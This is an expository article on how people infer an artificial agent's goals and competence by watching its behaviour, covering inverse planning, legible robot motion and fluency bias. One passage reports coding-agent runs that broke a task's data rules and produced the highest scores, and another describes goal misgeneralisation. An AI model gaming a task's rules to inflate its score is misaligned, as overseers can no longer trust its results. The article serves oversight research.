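# What people perceive when they watch an artificial agent act

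## What it means to judge an agent by watching it

People judge robots, game-playing programs and language-model agents largely by watching what they do, whether live, on video or in a log. Psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have studied how observers form these judgements and where they go wrong. Developers train agents on these judgements, and users and companies rely on them to approve or correct agents.

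Anyone who watches a video of an artificial agent at work soon judges, usually without noticing, what the agent wants, how good it is, and whether it is improving. Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot in a room of eight by eight tiles, where some tiles hold vases, two hold patches of dirt, and one is labelled "exit". On one run, the robot crosses the first patch, which vanishes, turns away from a vase, crosses the second patch and leaves. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of a robot in a simulated room like this at early, middle and late stages of its training. One answer was that the robot aimed "to clean the room efficiently"; another was that it had learned to deal with the dirt before heading for the exit.

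### From one run to the rule behind it

An agent is a program or robot that chooses a series of actions to carry out a task, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model finding its way through grids. They write the policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. In a grid, the situation is the agent's position, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A trajectory is the ordered record of each situation and action as the agent follows its policy from a starting tile. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) use the same word for a coding agent's full sequence of messages, which includes both the text the model produced and the output its tools returned.

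During training, the agent also receives a score at each step, called its reward. The total reward over a run is its return. The cleaning robot got an extra point for each patch of dirt. An observer is a person who judges the agent from its trajectory, whether or not they can intervene. Observers never see the policy, and they know the reward only if someone explains it to them, as Hilpert and colleagues did before showing their videos.

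A trajectory shows very little of the policy. If the start and the exit are in opposite corners, the shortest route takes 14 moves and leaves 49 of the 64 tiles untouched, so two robots that agree along that route and differ everywhere else can produce the same video. Even on each tile the robot crosses, the video shows only one action drawn from the policy, so a robot that turned away from the vase may do so 99 times in 100 or only 51.

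Chance plays a large part in what a language-model agent does on any one run. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, then followed different strategies. Runs still varied on a setting that should in theory remove the randomness. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks in business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third. A reviewer who opened only one of those logs could easily have formed a firm opinion of the agent based on whichever log they happened to open. Variation was also large in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), where differences between runs with the same setup made up about 54% of the variance in scores, even among genuine attempts at the task.

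More runs of the same kind would settle much of this, but not what the agent's goal is. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, faces the problem that infinitely many rewards can fit any one policy in a fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case: if the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every behaviour is optimal, including the one on the video. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that nobody can identify a reward from behaviour in a single task.

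How much this matters depends on what the observer needs to know. If all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome in a given use, the observer doesn't need to choose between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point formally. Someone who will only run the robot in this room, with the dirt in the same two places, doesn't need to know whether it heads for dirt or follows a route that happens to cross it, but they do need to know once the dirt moves.

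### What counts as being right

Competence has the clearest standard. Perceived competence is how capable an observer believes the agent to be, and it can be checked against the agent's measured success rate on stated tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) assigns each task a true success probability and treats each attempt as one sample of it. Repeated attempts estimate the probability, and an average over tasks gives the overall rate. A few attempts narrow the estimate very little. By the usual 95% criterion, a single success excludes only success rates below 5%, and three successes in a row exclude only those below about 37%.

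"Success rate" can mean several things. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. An observer who believes that this agent can do half the tasks is about right if it gets five attempts and needs to succeed only once, but badly wrong if it has to succeed every time. Anyone who asks observers about competence therefore has to say which kind of success rate they mean.

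A few runs may not be enough to rank two agents reliably. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent with a model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs also broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. If an observer spots the violation and marks such a run down, their judgment is better justified than the raw score.

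The standard for judging learning is the learning curve, which plots return or success against the amount of training. A single run cannot show improvement, because improvement is a difference between the policies an agent had at different times. Hilpert and colleagues therefore saved the cleaning robot's policy every 500 practice runs out of 10,000, joined recordings of the saved policies and cut the result into three clips. After each clip, viewers rated how far the robot had learned its task as a percentage. The ratings rose over time. Viewers also rated the cleaning robot as learning faster early on, and a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine as learning faster later. The agents' actual rewards showed the same difference. The ratings therefore matched the shape of the learning curves, but this does not show whether an individual viewer's rating of, say, 60% was accurate.

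A description of an agent's goal can be checked against the reward used to train the agent or against what the agent does when the situation changes, and these two standards can conflict. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" fit those levels equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on competently to the end. "It wants the coin" therefore matches the training reward but not the agent's behaviour. For an observer who has to predict the agent, behaviour in changed situations is the better standard.

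A new situation helps an observer distinguish between two goals only if they would lead the agent to act differently in it. The same dash to the right would also fit an agent that heads for tall walls, and Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to favour "move right" over that explanation. Seeing an agent in enough different situations can remove almost all of this ambiguity, though few observers see anything close to that much variety. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in sufficiently different environments reveals the reward up to a constant, for agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness.

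An agent's past behaviour can leave serious uncertainty about what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. They construct two internal models of the disease that both fit everything anyone has seen the agent do. When patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, A succeeds for 20% of them and B for 80% under one model, while A succeeds for 80% and B for 40% under the other. The agent will choose the treatment that does better under its own model, but an observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which treatment that is.

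An agent's ability also affects what observers can infer about its goal. Arghal and colleagues write that there is "no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to agents. They point out that steady failure may show a lack of ability and reveal nothing about the goal. Success can also mislead. In one of their grids, the agent picked up a key in 17% of runs even though there was no door to open. Someone who watched one of those runs might well report that the agent wanted the key, while someone who watched one of the other runs probably would not, although three-quarters of the agent's wasted moves went towards it.

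Intent has the least settled standard of all. Saying that an agent *meant* to do something implies that it had certain beliefs and acted on them, not just that its behaviour serves a goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often guess the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal is hungry or afraid, for example, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's desires are in doubt as well as its beliefs, and there may be no ground truth about exactly which ones it has.

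Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that walks towards cheese may want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and an observer cannot tell which from the walk alone. In a grid with no cheese, wandering at random does as well as any other plan, so comparing the mouse's behaviour with the best possible plan cannot show whether it wants cheese. On their account, a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well some formal model fits the system.

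That conclusion is probably stronger than an observer needs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever doing so predicts its behaviour, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Smith and colleagues adopt this strategy, and they think deliberate deception by an AI system is identifiable in principle. On this view, "it meant to hide the error" is a claim about what the agent would do in other circumstances, for instance if the error no longer affected its score, and an observer can test that claim. If two accounts of an agent's intent predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, there is no standard for choosing between them.

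It is important to check what observers think they saw. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in the 1970s watched apes sign and noted down the most impressive feats. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the videos of his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it.

### How people use these judgements

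Trajectory-based oversight means training, approving or correcting an agent on the strength of people's judgements of its trajectories. It takes four main forms:

- Comparing runs: a person picks the better of two trajectories, and developers turn many such picks, known as preference comparisons, into a reward for training.
- Correcting an agent live: a user approves or refuses an action as it comes up, or stops the robot short of the vase.
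- Reviewing a finished run: a reviewer goes through the log and the output, and accepts the work or sends it back.
- Deciding on deployment: a team watches or scores some runs and decides whether to trust the agent with many more that nobody will watch.

The gap between trajectory and policy matters more for some of the four uses than for others. A reviewer who only has to say whether the robot broke a vase on Tuesday needs only Tuesday's run. A team deciding on deployment is making a claim about the policy, so the number and variety of runs matter most to them. The uses also affect one another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that developers can train later models on users' interactions with an agent, so a careless approval may shape a later agent that someone has to approve.

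Fluency bias is the tendency to take an agent's smooth, quick or articulate behaviour as a sign of more competence or correctness than it shows. The term is a convenient name for related findings from separate lines of research. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), pauses made a robot arm seem less competent, though extra speed barely helped. Mitchell and colleagues cite users who took ChatGPT's fluent style for accuracy. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) concerns evaluators who cannot tell a simulated agent's valid decisions from its invalid ones when the justifications are well written.

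Goal attribution is an observer's judgement of what an agent is trying to achieve. It is anthropomorphic when it credits the agent with human aims or deliberation that the agent lacks. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), complex or goal-directed behaviour encourages observers to think this way. Before their main study, Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine people who watched a small figure learn to cross a frozen lake. At least one inferred that the figure was trying to get across "as safely as possible", although its reward contained no term for safety.

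## Asking what the agent is trying to do

People see goals in the movements of things far simpler than a robot. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 of them, all women, to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

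Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and asked what each one was like and why it acted as it did. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or in similar terms. They agreed less about the reason for the fight. Half said two men were fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's character, and one thought the large triangle was a mother angry with her two children for coming home late. Another 44 students saw the film backwards, which puts its causes and effects out of order, and all but two still described human actions. Their stories varied much more, and one was about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

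Heider and Simmel's experiment showed that people attribute goals without being asked to, based on movement alone. They said explicitly that they were studying how viewers' responses depended on what was on the screen, not whether those responses were correct. The cardboard triangles had no goals, so we can't use the results to estimate how often people misread an agent that does have one.

*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* found the same effect with 32 new colour films, each designed around a social plot. The 66 viewers read social meaning into the films without prompting, though how much they did so varied by viewer and by film.

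People attribute little intention to an agent when its movement gives little sign of any. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality* (Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that score viewers' descriptions for intention on a scale from 0 to 5. Descriptions of triangles bouncing around at random averaged between 0.12 and 0.47, while descriptions of triangles that chased, fought or danced averaged between 2.21 and 2.64. Scores were higher again for triangles that seemed to trick or coax each other. In one of their own experiments, the researchers introduced the triangles as people. This raised the scores for random movement and for chasing, but not for movement that already suggested one triangle was reacting to the other's state of mind.

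### The assumption of efficiency

Movement looks purposeful in good part because it seems an efficient way of getting somewhere. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported that one-year-olds already interpret movement as the behaviour of a rational agent. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes the method. Infants repeatedly watch a small circle reach a large one by jumping over a rectangle, until their interest fades. The experimenters then take the rectangle away. Infants of 9 and 12 months look longer when the circle makes its familiar jump than when it goes straight across, even though they have never seen the straight route. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that something has violated an infant's expectations.

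Csibra and Gergely explain this by a principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. Jumping to reach the large circle stops making sense once the rectangle that blocked the way is gone.

An observer can apply the principle without thinking about minds. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome. "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire for that outcome to the chicken. They argue that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and that children later extend it to beliefs and desires. Someone watching an artificial agent can therefore pick the wrong outcome, or pick the right one and add a human wish or worry that the agent does not have.

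Other researchers asked whether infants were reasoning about efficiency or had only learned that things travel in straight lines, or that this particular circle jumped just high enough to clear whatever was in front of it. Liu and Spelke (2017) tested these possibilities with 60 infants in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*. In one experiment, a red ball with a face jumped over tall barriers and then met a very low one. Infants looked for about 16 seconds on average when it jumped as high as before, and for about 11 seconds when it made a new, lower jump. In another experiment, the ball had been making high jumps with nothing in its way, and infants still expected an efficient jump once a barrier appeared.

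That last result suggests that people assume efficiency from the start, and that a record of wasteful behaviour does not easily dislodge the assumption, at least in infants. This matters for judging artificial agents because a trained program may well carry over habits that serve no purpose in the situation at hand, and an observer who assumes efficiency will look for a purpose anyway.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

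Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into arithmetic. Planning runs from a goal to a series of actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, from the actions to the goal that probably produced them. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Here P(goal) is how probable the observer thought a goal was before seeing the actions, and P(actions | goal) is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two probabilities for each goal under consideration, then scales the results to add up to 1. All these probabilities depend on the surroundings, such as where the walls are.

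To fill in P(actions | goal), the observer needs some idea of how an agent with a goal behaves. Baker and colleagues use a softmax rule:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal).

In the mazes, the value of an action is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by taking that action, and the cost is mainly distance. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action, from moving at random when β is zero to almost always taking the best available step when β is very large.

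In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot cross small mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. The film paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The walls affected their ratings as much as the direction of travel did. Goal A lay at the top right and B at the bottom right, with a wall between them and the dot. When the wall had a gap, a dot heading for B would have used it. If the dot went around the end of the wall instead, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps suited both equally.

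Another 16 people judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point on its route. In a third experiment, 23 people saw complete routes and then predicted how the same agent would travel from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a rule of thumb that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. The figures are correlations with the viewers' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

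| What the observer is supposed to assume | Judging live | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop before it | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best fits are very good, but no single version of the model produces all of them. Viewers seem to have allowed for changes of mind when judging a single route and for planned stops when predicting from several. The rule of thumb predicts live judgements almost as well as anything else. It fails mainly where the earlier part of the route matters, as with the gap in the wall, and where people have to predict a new route. So a person half-watching an agent may be doing little more than extending its last move.

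Small changes in wording may alter these judgements too. In the hindsight experiment, the best-fitting β fell from 2 to 0.5, so each movement counted for less. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed by mentioning that scientists were not sure how the creatures in the film decided where to go.

All these correlations measure how well a formula reproduces what people think. People can be wrong even when the correlation is high, and the formula makes it easy to see how.

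### An observer who considers only goals will find one

Suppose a robot is in a long corridor with a charging point, A, at the right-hand end and a door, B, at the left. The robot loses one point for each tile between it and its goal, and β is 1. A step to the right leaves it two tiles nearer to A than a step to the left would. The softmax rule therefore gives a step to the right a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, if its goal is A, and 0.12 if its goal is B.

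The robot takes two steps to the right. An observer who at first thought A and B equally likely compares 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 for A with 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 for B. Scaling these numbers to add up to 1 makes A 98% likely.

Suppose the observer also considers a third explanation, that the robot always goes right, whatever is there. Under that explanation, each step has a probability of 1, and so do the two steps together. If all three explanations are equally likely at the start, the products are 0.774, 0.014 and 1. Adding the third explanation lowers the probability of A from 98% to about 43%, even though the robot has done nothing different. "Always goes right" now has a probability of 56%.

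Watching for longer does not help. After ten steps to the right, an observer who considers only A and B is almost certain that the robot wants A, while an observer with the longer list gives that explanation a probability of 22%. If the robot never makes a mistake on its way to a goal, "wants A" and "always goes right" predict exactly the same steps, so no number of steps can distinguish them.

An equal starting probability may seem too high for an explanation as dull as "always goes right". If the observer instead gives it 10% and splits the rest between the two goals, the probability of goal A is 77% after two steps. It returns to 98% only if "always goes right" starts at zero.

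An observer who considers only goals as explanations must divide all their belief among goals, however strange the behaviour. This plausibly explains how anthropomorphic goal attribution arises. Baker and colleagues limited their viewers' explanations in this way by describing the dots as members of an intelligent alien species and marking the possible goals with letters. They point out that in real life people must also judge whether a moving thing is an agent at all, and they sketch an extended model that weighs purposeful motion against other kinds. People who watch a real agent come up with their own possible explanations, probably based on what a person would want in that situation. They can easily think of a charging point as a goal, but are less likely to consider a fixed habit of going right, because people seldom behave like that.

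### When the agent has learned something else

The coin-game agent of Langosco and colleagues had learned something close to "always goes right". Their work popularised the idea of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it to achieve. Going right and collecting the coin both explained the agent's behaviour in the training levels, so watching those levels would not have changed what an observer already believed, and most people who see a coin in a game believe that it is there to be collected.

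That agent was small and is now of historical interest, but the same difficulty arises again with Arghal and colleagues' key-collecting language model and Bellot and colleagues' medical agent.

The list of possible goals also has no natural end. The corridor illustrates why so many rewards can fit one policy. Suppose the robot loses a point for each step and stops when it reaches A. Now add a bonus of one point for every tile it moves nearer to A, and a penalty of one point for every tile it moves away. On any route that ends at A, the bonuses and penalties add up to the robot's starting distance from A, however much it wandered, so the best route is the same with or without them. A robot rewarded for every bit of progress and a robot rewarded only for finishing quickly will behave identically in this corridor, and an observer watching there can neither confirm nor refute the claim that the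 robot is "enjoying getting closer".

A related problem is that an elaborate goal can fit any behaviour better than a simple one. A person who walks home by an odd route, for example, might have wanted to visit every street corner on it in turn. Baker and colleagues' route-prediction experiment shows that people assume a simple goal unless the evidence for a more complicated one is strong. Viewers inferred a planned stop when the detour was large, and became surer when the agent passed through the same spot from several starting points. This assumption works well for everyday human behaviour, but it is less clear that training a machine tends to produce the goals that people find simple.

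### Whether people treat robots as having intentions

The intentional stance is one of three that Dennett described. Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch summarise the other two in *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*. A person taking the physical stance uses the laws of nature to make predictions, such as where a ball will land. A person taking the design stance relies on what a thing is built to do, as when pressing a button and expecting the usual result.

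People do not always take the intentional stance towards robots. Bossema and colleagues describe a study by Marchesi and colleagues, who showed people sequences of photographs of a human-like robot and asked them to move a slider between a mechanical explanation and a mental one. About 70% of the explanations people favoured were mechanical. Bossema and colleagues also describe a study by de Graaf and Malle, who found that people explained robots' behaviour with much the same concepts as those they used for human behaviour, but referred more often to the program or the programmers and less often to desires.

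These results look very different from Heider and Simmel's, perhaps partly because Marchesi and colleagues offered people a mechanical explanation. Heider and Simmel's students had to think of one themselves, and only one student did. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove the point, but the corridor example also suggests it. A researcher who asks "What is the robot trying to do?" has already narrowed the list of possible explanations. It takes almost no effort to add options such as "it does this everywhere" or "it is not after anything in particular".

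Surprise can affect whether expressive movement makes an agent seem intentional. Bossema and colleagues showed 108 people videos of a faceless pillar, actually a robot arm inside a flexible tube, which moved either mechanically or more expressively. Its reactions, for example to a yellow brick among blue ones, were either expected or surprising. Expressive movement led people to see more intention, but only when the behaviour was surprising. Bossema and colleagues also cite Terada's argument that people don't need to attribute intentions to a machine while its design explains what it does, but may do so when no mechanical cause seems to explain its behaviour. If this is right, some of an agent's errors may look more deliberate than its routine successes.

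Yet odd behaviour can also make people doubt that there is a goal. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, with agents that had learned by trial and error to go to either apples or pears in a simulated field. They told 11 students that the agent was after one or the other, and asked them to estimate the probability of each frame by frame. They compared these estimates with those from a model based on the same kind of reasoning as inverse planning. On runs where the agent went straight to its target, the students' estimates and the model's correlated at 0.90. On misleading runs, where the agent approached one kind of fruit and then turned away, the correlation was only 0.46.

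The students' comments help to explain the gap. On one misleading run, an agent trained to find pears headed first for the apples. When an agent changed direction, some students gasped and said that it seemed not to have noticed a pear or to have lost sight of it. They revised their view of what the agent knew rather than of its goal. That may be right when watching a person, but it can explain away almost any failure, whatever goal the observer has assumed. In fact the agents chose their actions partly at random and tended to dither when they could not find their target. Other students found it hard to choose between apples and pears, and Fukuchi and colleagues suspect that they doubted whether the agent was after either and settled on roughly 50%. A rating of 50% can therefore mean that a student thought both goals equally likely or that they doubted both, and researchers can only distinguish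 the two by offering "neither" as a separate answer.

The study had only 11 students, and Fukuchi and colleagues left two of them out of the analysis. These two thought that an agent was more likely to want an apple if it started in front of one, although the instructions said that starting positions were random. Excluding them was reasonable for a test of how people interpret actions, but their assumption shows that some observers attribute a goal before the agent has done anything.

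### Moving the supposed goal

Many people would defend talk of goals despite this. Dennett considers it justified wherever it predicts what an agent will do. "It wants the charger" is short and easy to understand, and it may correctly predict where the robot will be in a minute. In the levels where Langosco and colleagues trained their agent, "it wants the coin" would have predicted its movements about as well as a full account of its workings, with far less effort.

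This is a good defence of describing an agent by its goal, but a goal is also supposed to explain why the agent would behave differently if things were arranged differently. An observer who relies on the description in new situations therefore needs to know whether it still predicts what the agent does, and can find out by moving the supposed goal and watching again.

Suppose someone swaps the charging point and the door in the corridor, so that A is now on the left. A robot that wants A should step left with probability 0.88, while a robot that always goes right will certainly step right. Before the swap, the observer with three explanations gave a 43% probability to the robot wanting A. A single step to the right now cuts that to about 8% and raises "always goes right" to 90%. A single step to the left would instead raise the probability that it wants A above 99%, and ten more steps in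 the old corridor could not have produced either change.

An observer who considers only goals does badly on the same test. They start out 98% sure that the robot wants A, and after one step to the right they are still 88% sure. A second step brings them to even odds, and after a third they are 88% sure that it wants the door. By the time the robot has gone right five times, they have confidently believed in two goals that it does not have, one after the other. Many people would explain the switch by saying that the robot had changed its mind, the assumption that best matched how Baker and colleagues' viewers judged a single route.

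Moving the goal is one of several ways to test what an agent is trying to do. An observer can also remove an obstacle, as Gergely and Csibra did with the rectangle. If the agent made its detour to reach the goal, the detour should disappear. Another option is to start the agent from different places, since an agent that keeps arriving at the same spot from different directions is unlikely to be repeating a fixed series of movements. Not every change helps, however. Langosco and colleagues would have learned almost nothing by moving the coin a little higher on the right-hand wall.

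An agent may run past the coin because it can't see or reach the coin's new location. The observer should rule this out before concluding anything about the agent's goal.

The test also helps to decide how much of a human-sounding description to keep. The interviewee who said that Hilpert and colleagues' figure on the frozen lake was concerned for safety implied that it would also avoid new kinds of danger. The description is useful if the figure would do so. If it avoids only the holes that ended its practice runs, "it avoids those holes" predicts its behavior just as well without implying anything about other hazards.

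### Motion designed to reveal a goal

Robot designers can choose movements that make a robot's goal easier to infer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, while legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and confidently.

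The most predictable movement can differ from the one that best reveals the goal, as when a robot reaches for one of two bottles standing close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could be aimed at either bottle. If the target is the right-hand bottle and the robot first swings its hand out to the right, the path is less predictable, but an observer can tell much sooner which bottle it is reaching for. This gives a person more time to react if they have to stop the robot.

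Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) set out the mathematics in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, such as the length of its path. Predictability is then exp(−C), which falls as the whole movement becomes more costly. For legibility, they use Bayes' rule as Baker and colleagues did. When the hand has travelled from its start S to a point Q, the probability of a goal G is

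P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)) × P(G),

where V is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The formula asks how much the robot would have wasted so far if G were its goal. A goal that makes the movement look wasteful becomes less likely.

The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, with more weight on the early part:

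legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the movement. A rough version uses four moments, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose an observer gives the right bottle probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 during a straight reach, and 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 during a reach with a swing. The observer is equally sure at the end of both, but the weighted average is 0.56 for the straight reach and 0.71 for the swing.

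To see whether real observers agreed, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two types of movement was statistically reliable, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

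Others imagined how the reach would go and then rated how well the video matched. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each described a different reach. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The mathematics depends on what the observer thinks is efficient for this particular machine, and observers do not agree on this when the robot is unfamiliar.

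Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In some layouts, a computer instructed only to raise the legibility score will keep bending the path outwards indefinitely, because each further bend makes the rival goal look less likely. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggeration up to a certain cost made the goal clearer to viewers, but beyond it viewers became confused and less confident about the robot's intention. They therefore had the computer keep the cost below a fixed ceiling. The formula divides probability only among the listed goals, like the observer in the corridor who considers only A and B, whereas human viewers who see a strange enough movement start to think that the robot is broken or is doing something else entirely.

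### Telling people what they need to know

A robot that makes its goal clear can still be of little help if the observer needs to know something else. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) show this in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. They had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot used five steering methods. One made its destination clear. Another picked a side to pass on at random and signalled it, and two more signalled a side while adapting to how the person was walking. The fifth avoided collisions without trying to signal anything.

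Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest point a person and the robot had settled on paths that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. The pair settled 1.2 to 1.6 seconds beforehand with the three methods that signalled a side, about 0.3 seconds beforehand with no signalling, and less than 0.1 seconds beforehand when the robot signalled its destination. People rated the two adaptive methods as the most competent, at about 5.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.6 for the robot that signalled its destination. Some complained that the robot signalling its destination ignored where they were.

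This is because the robot was always heading for the far end of the hallway, so making its destination clear meant driving straight down the middle. That didn't tell the walkers what they wanted to know, which was whether to keep left or right.

Some of the benefit may have come from the robot getting out of the way, because the adaptive methods did more to avoid a collision and the timing measure depends on the movements of both parties. Goyal and colleagues also added this measure after their questionnaire had failed to show a difference. But early signalling itself seems to have helped. The robot that chose its side at random often went against the side people usually took, yet encounters with it still resolved well before those with the robots that signalled no side.

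In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer differed between the methods, but the timings did. Encounters resolved 2.4 and 1.8 seconds ahead with the two adaptive methods and 0.8 seconds ahead with no signalling. The distracted walkers were responding to the robot's movements, even though this did not show in their ratings.

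Even in the first study, when people had nothing else to attend to, their ratings of legibility did not differ significantly between the methods. Goyal and colleagues had asked them whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go. The corridor had two ends, so people could probably always tell. Asking which side the robot was going to take might have produced a different result.

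## Asking how capable the agent is

An observer who has worked out what an agent is trying to do still has to judge how well it can do it. The outcome is the most direct evidence, but a supervisor often has to decide whether to step in before seeing it, and one success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again. Observers therefore also consider how directly the agent heads for its goal, how fast it moves, where it pauses, how smooth it looks and, if it talks, how well it speaks.

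Researchers usually study these cues by changing one while keeping the agent's real ability the same. If people then rate the agent as more capable, they are responding to something other than its ability. But such experiments can't measure how often the cue misleads people in ordinary life. Smooth movement might go with skill in nine robots out of ten and still mislead every participant in an experiment where the smoother robot is no more skilled.

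### Why ease looks like skill

The idea of fluency bias comes from psychology, where fluency means how easily a person takes something in. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes experiments by Carpenter and colleagues in which students thought they learned more from a lecturer who stood upright and made eye contact, even when the lecturer's manner did not affect how much they learned. Judging an artificial agent as capable because of its pleasant delivery would be a similar mistake, but the experiments support such a bias only by analogy, because the students were judging their own learning, not the lecturer's expertise.

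Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Ease may create a feeling of confidence directly, or people may believe that whatever is easy to take in is also easy to remember. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested both explanations in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, using words that were easier or harder to see, and concluded that both contribute. If the same is true of watching robots, a warning that smooth movement doesn't prove ability might correct the belief without removing the feeling of confidence.

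People also learn from experience how to interpret ease. *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* reviews experiments in which people who had first met items in a hard-to-process form later took difficulty as a sign that they had seen an item before. On this account, people respond to the gap between the ease they expect and the ease they experience. Typists were most likely to notice their own errors when typing felt either less or more fluent than usual.

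People can reasonably learn to take smoothness as a sign of skill in other people, because a cook who chops quickly and evenly has usually had a lot of practice. But a robot arm may move smoothly because of a motion controller that has nothing to do with whether it picked up the right object. Similarly, a language model writes good sentences whether or not the work they describe is sound.

Researchers who study human-robot teamwork use "fluency" differently, to mean how smoothly a person and a robot coordinate, for instance when one hands the other a cup without either having to wait. Fluency in that sense is part of doing the job well.

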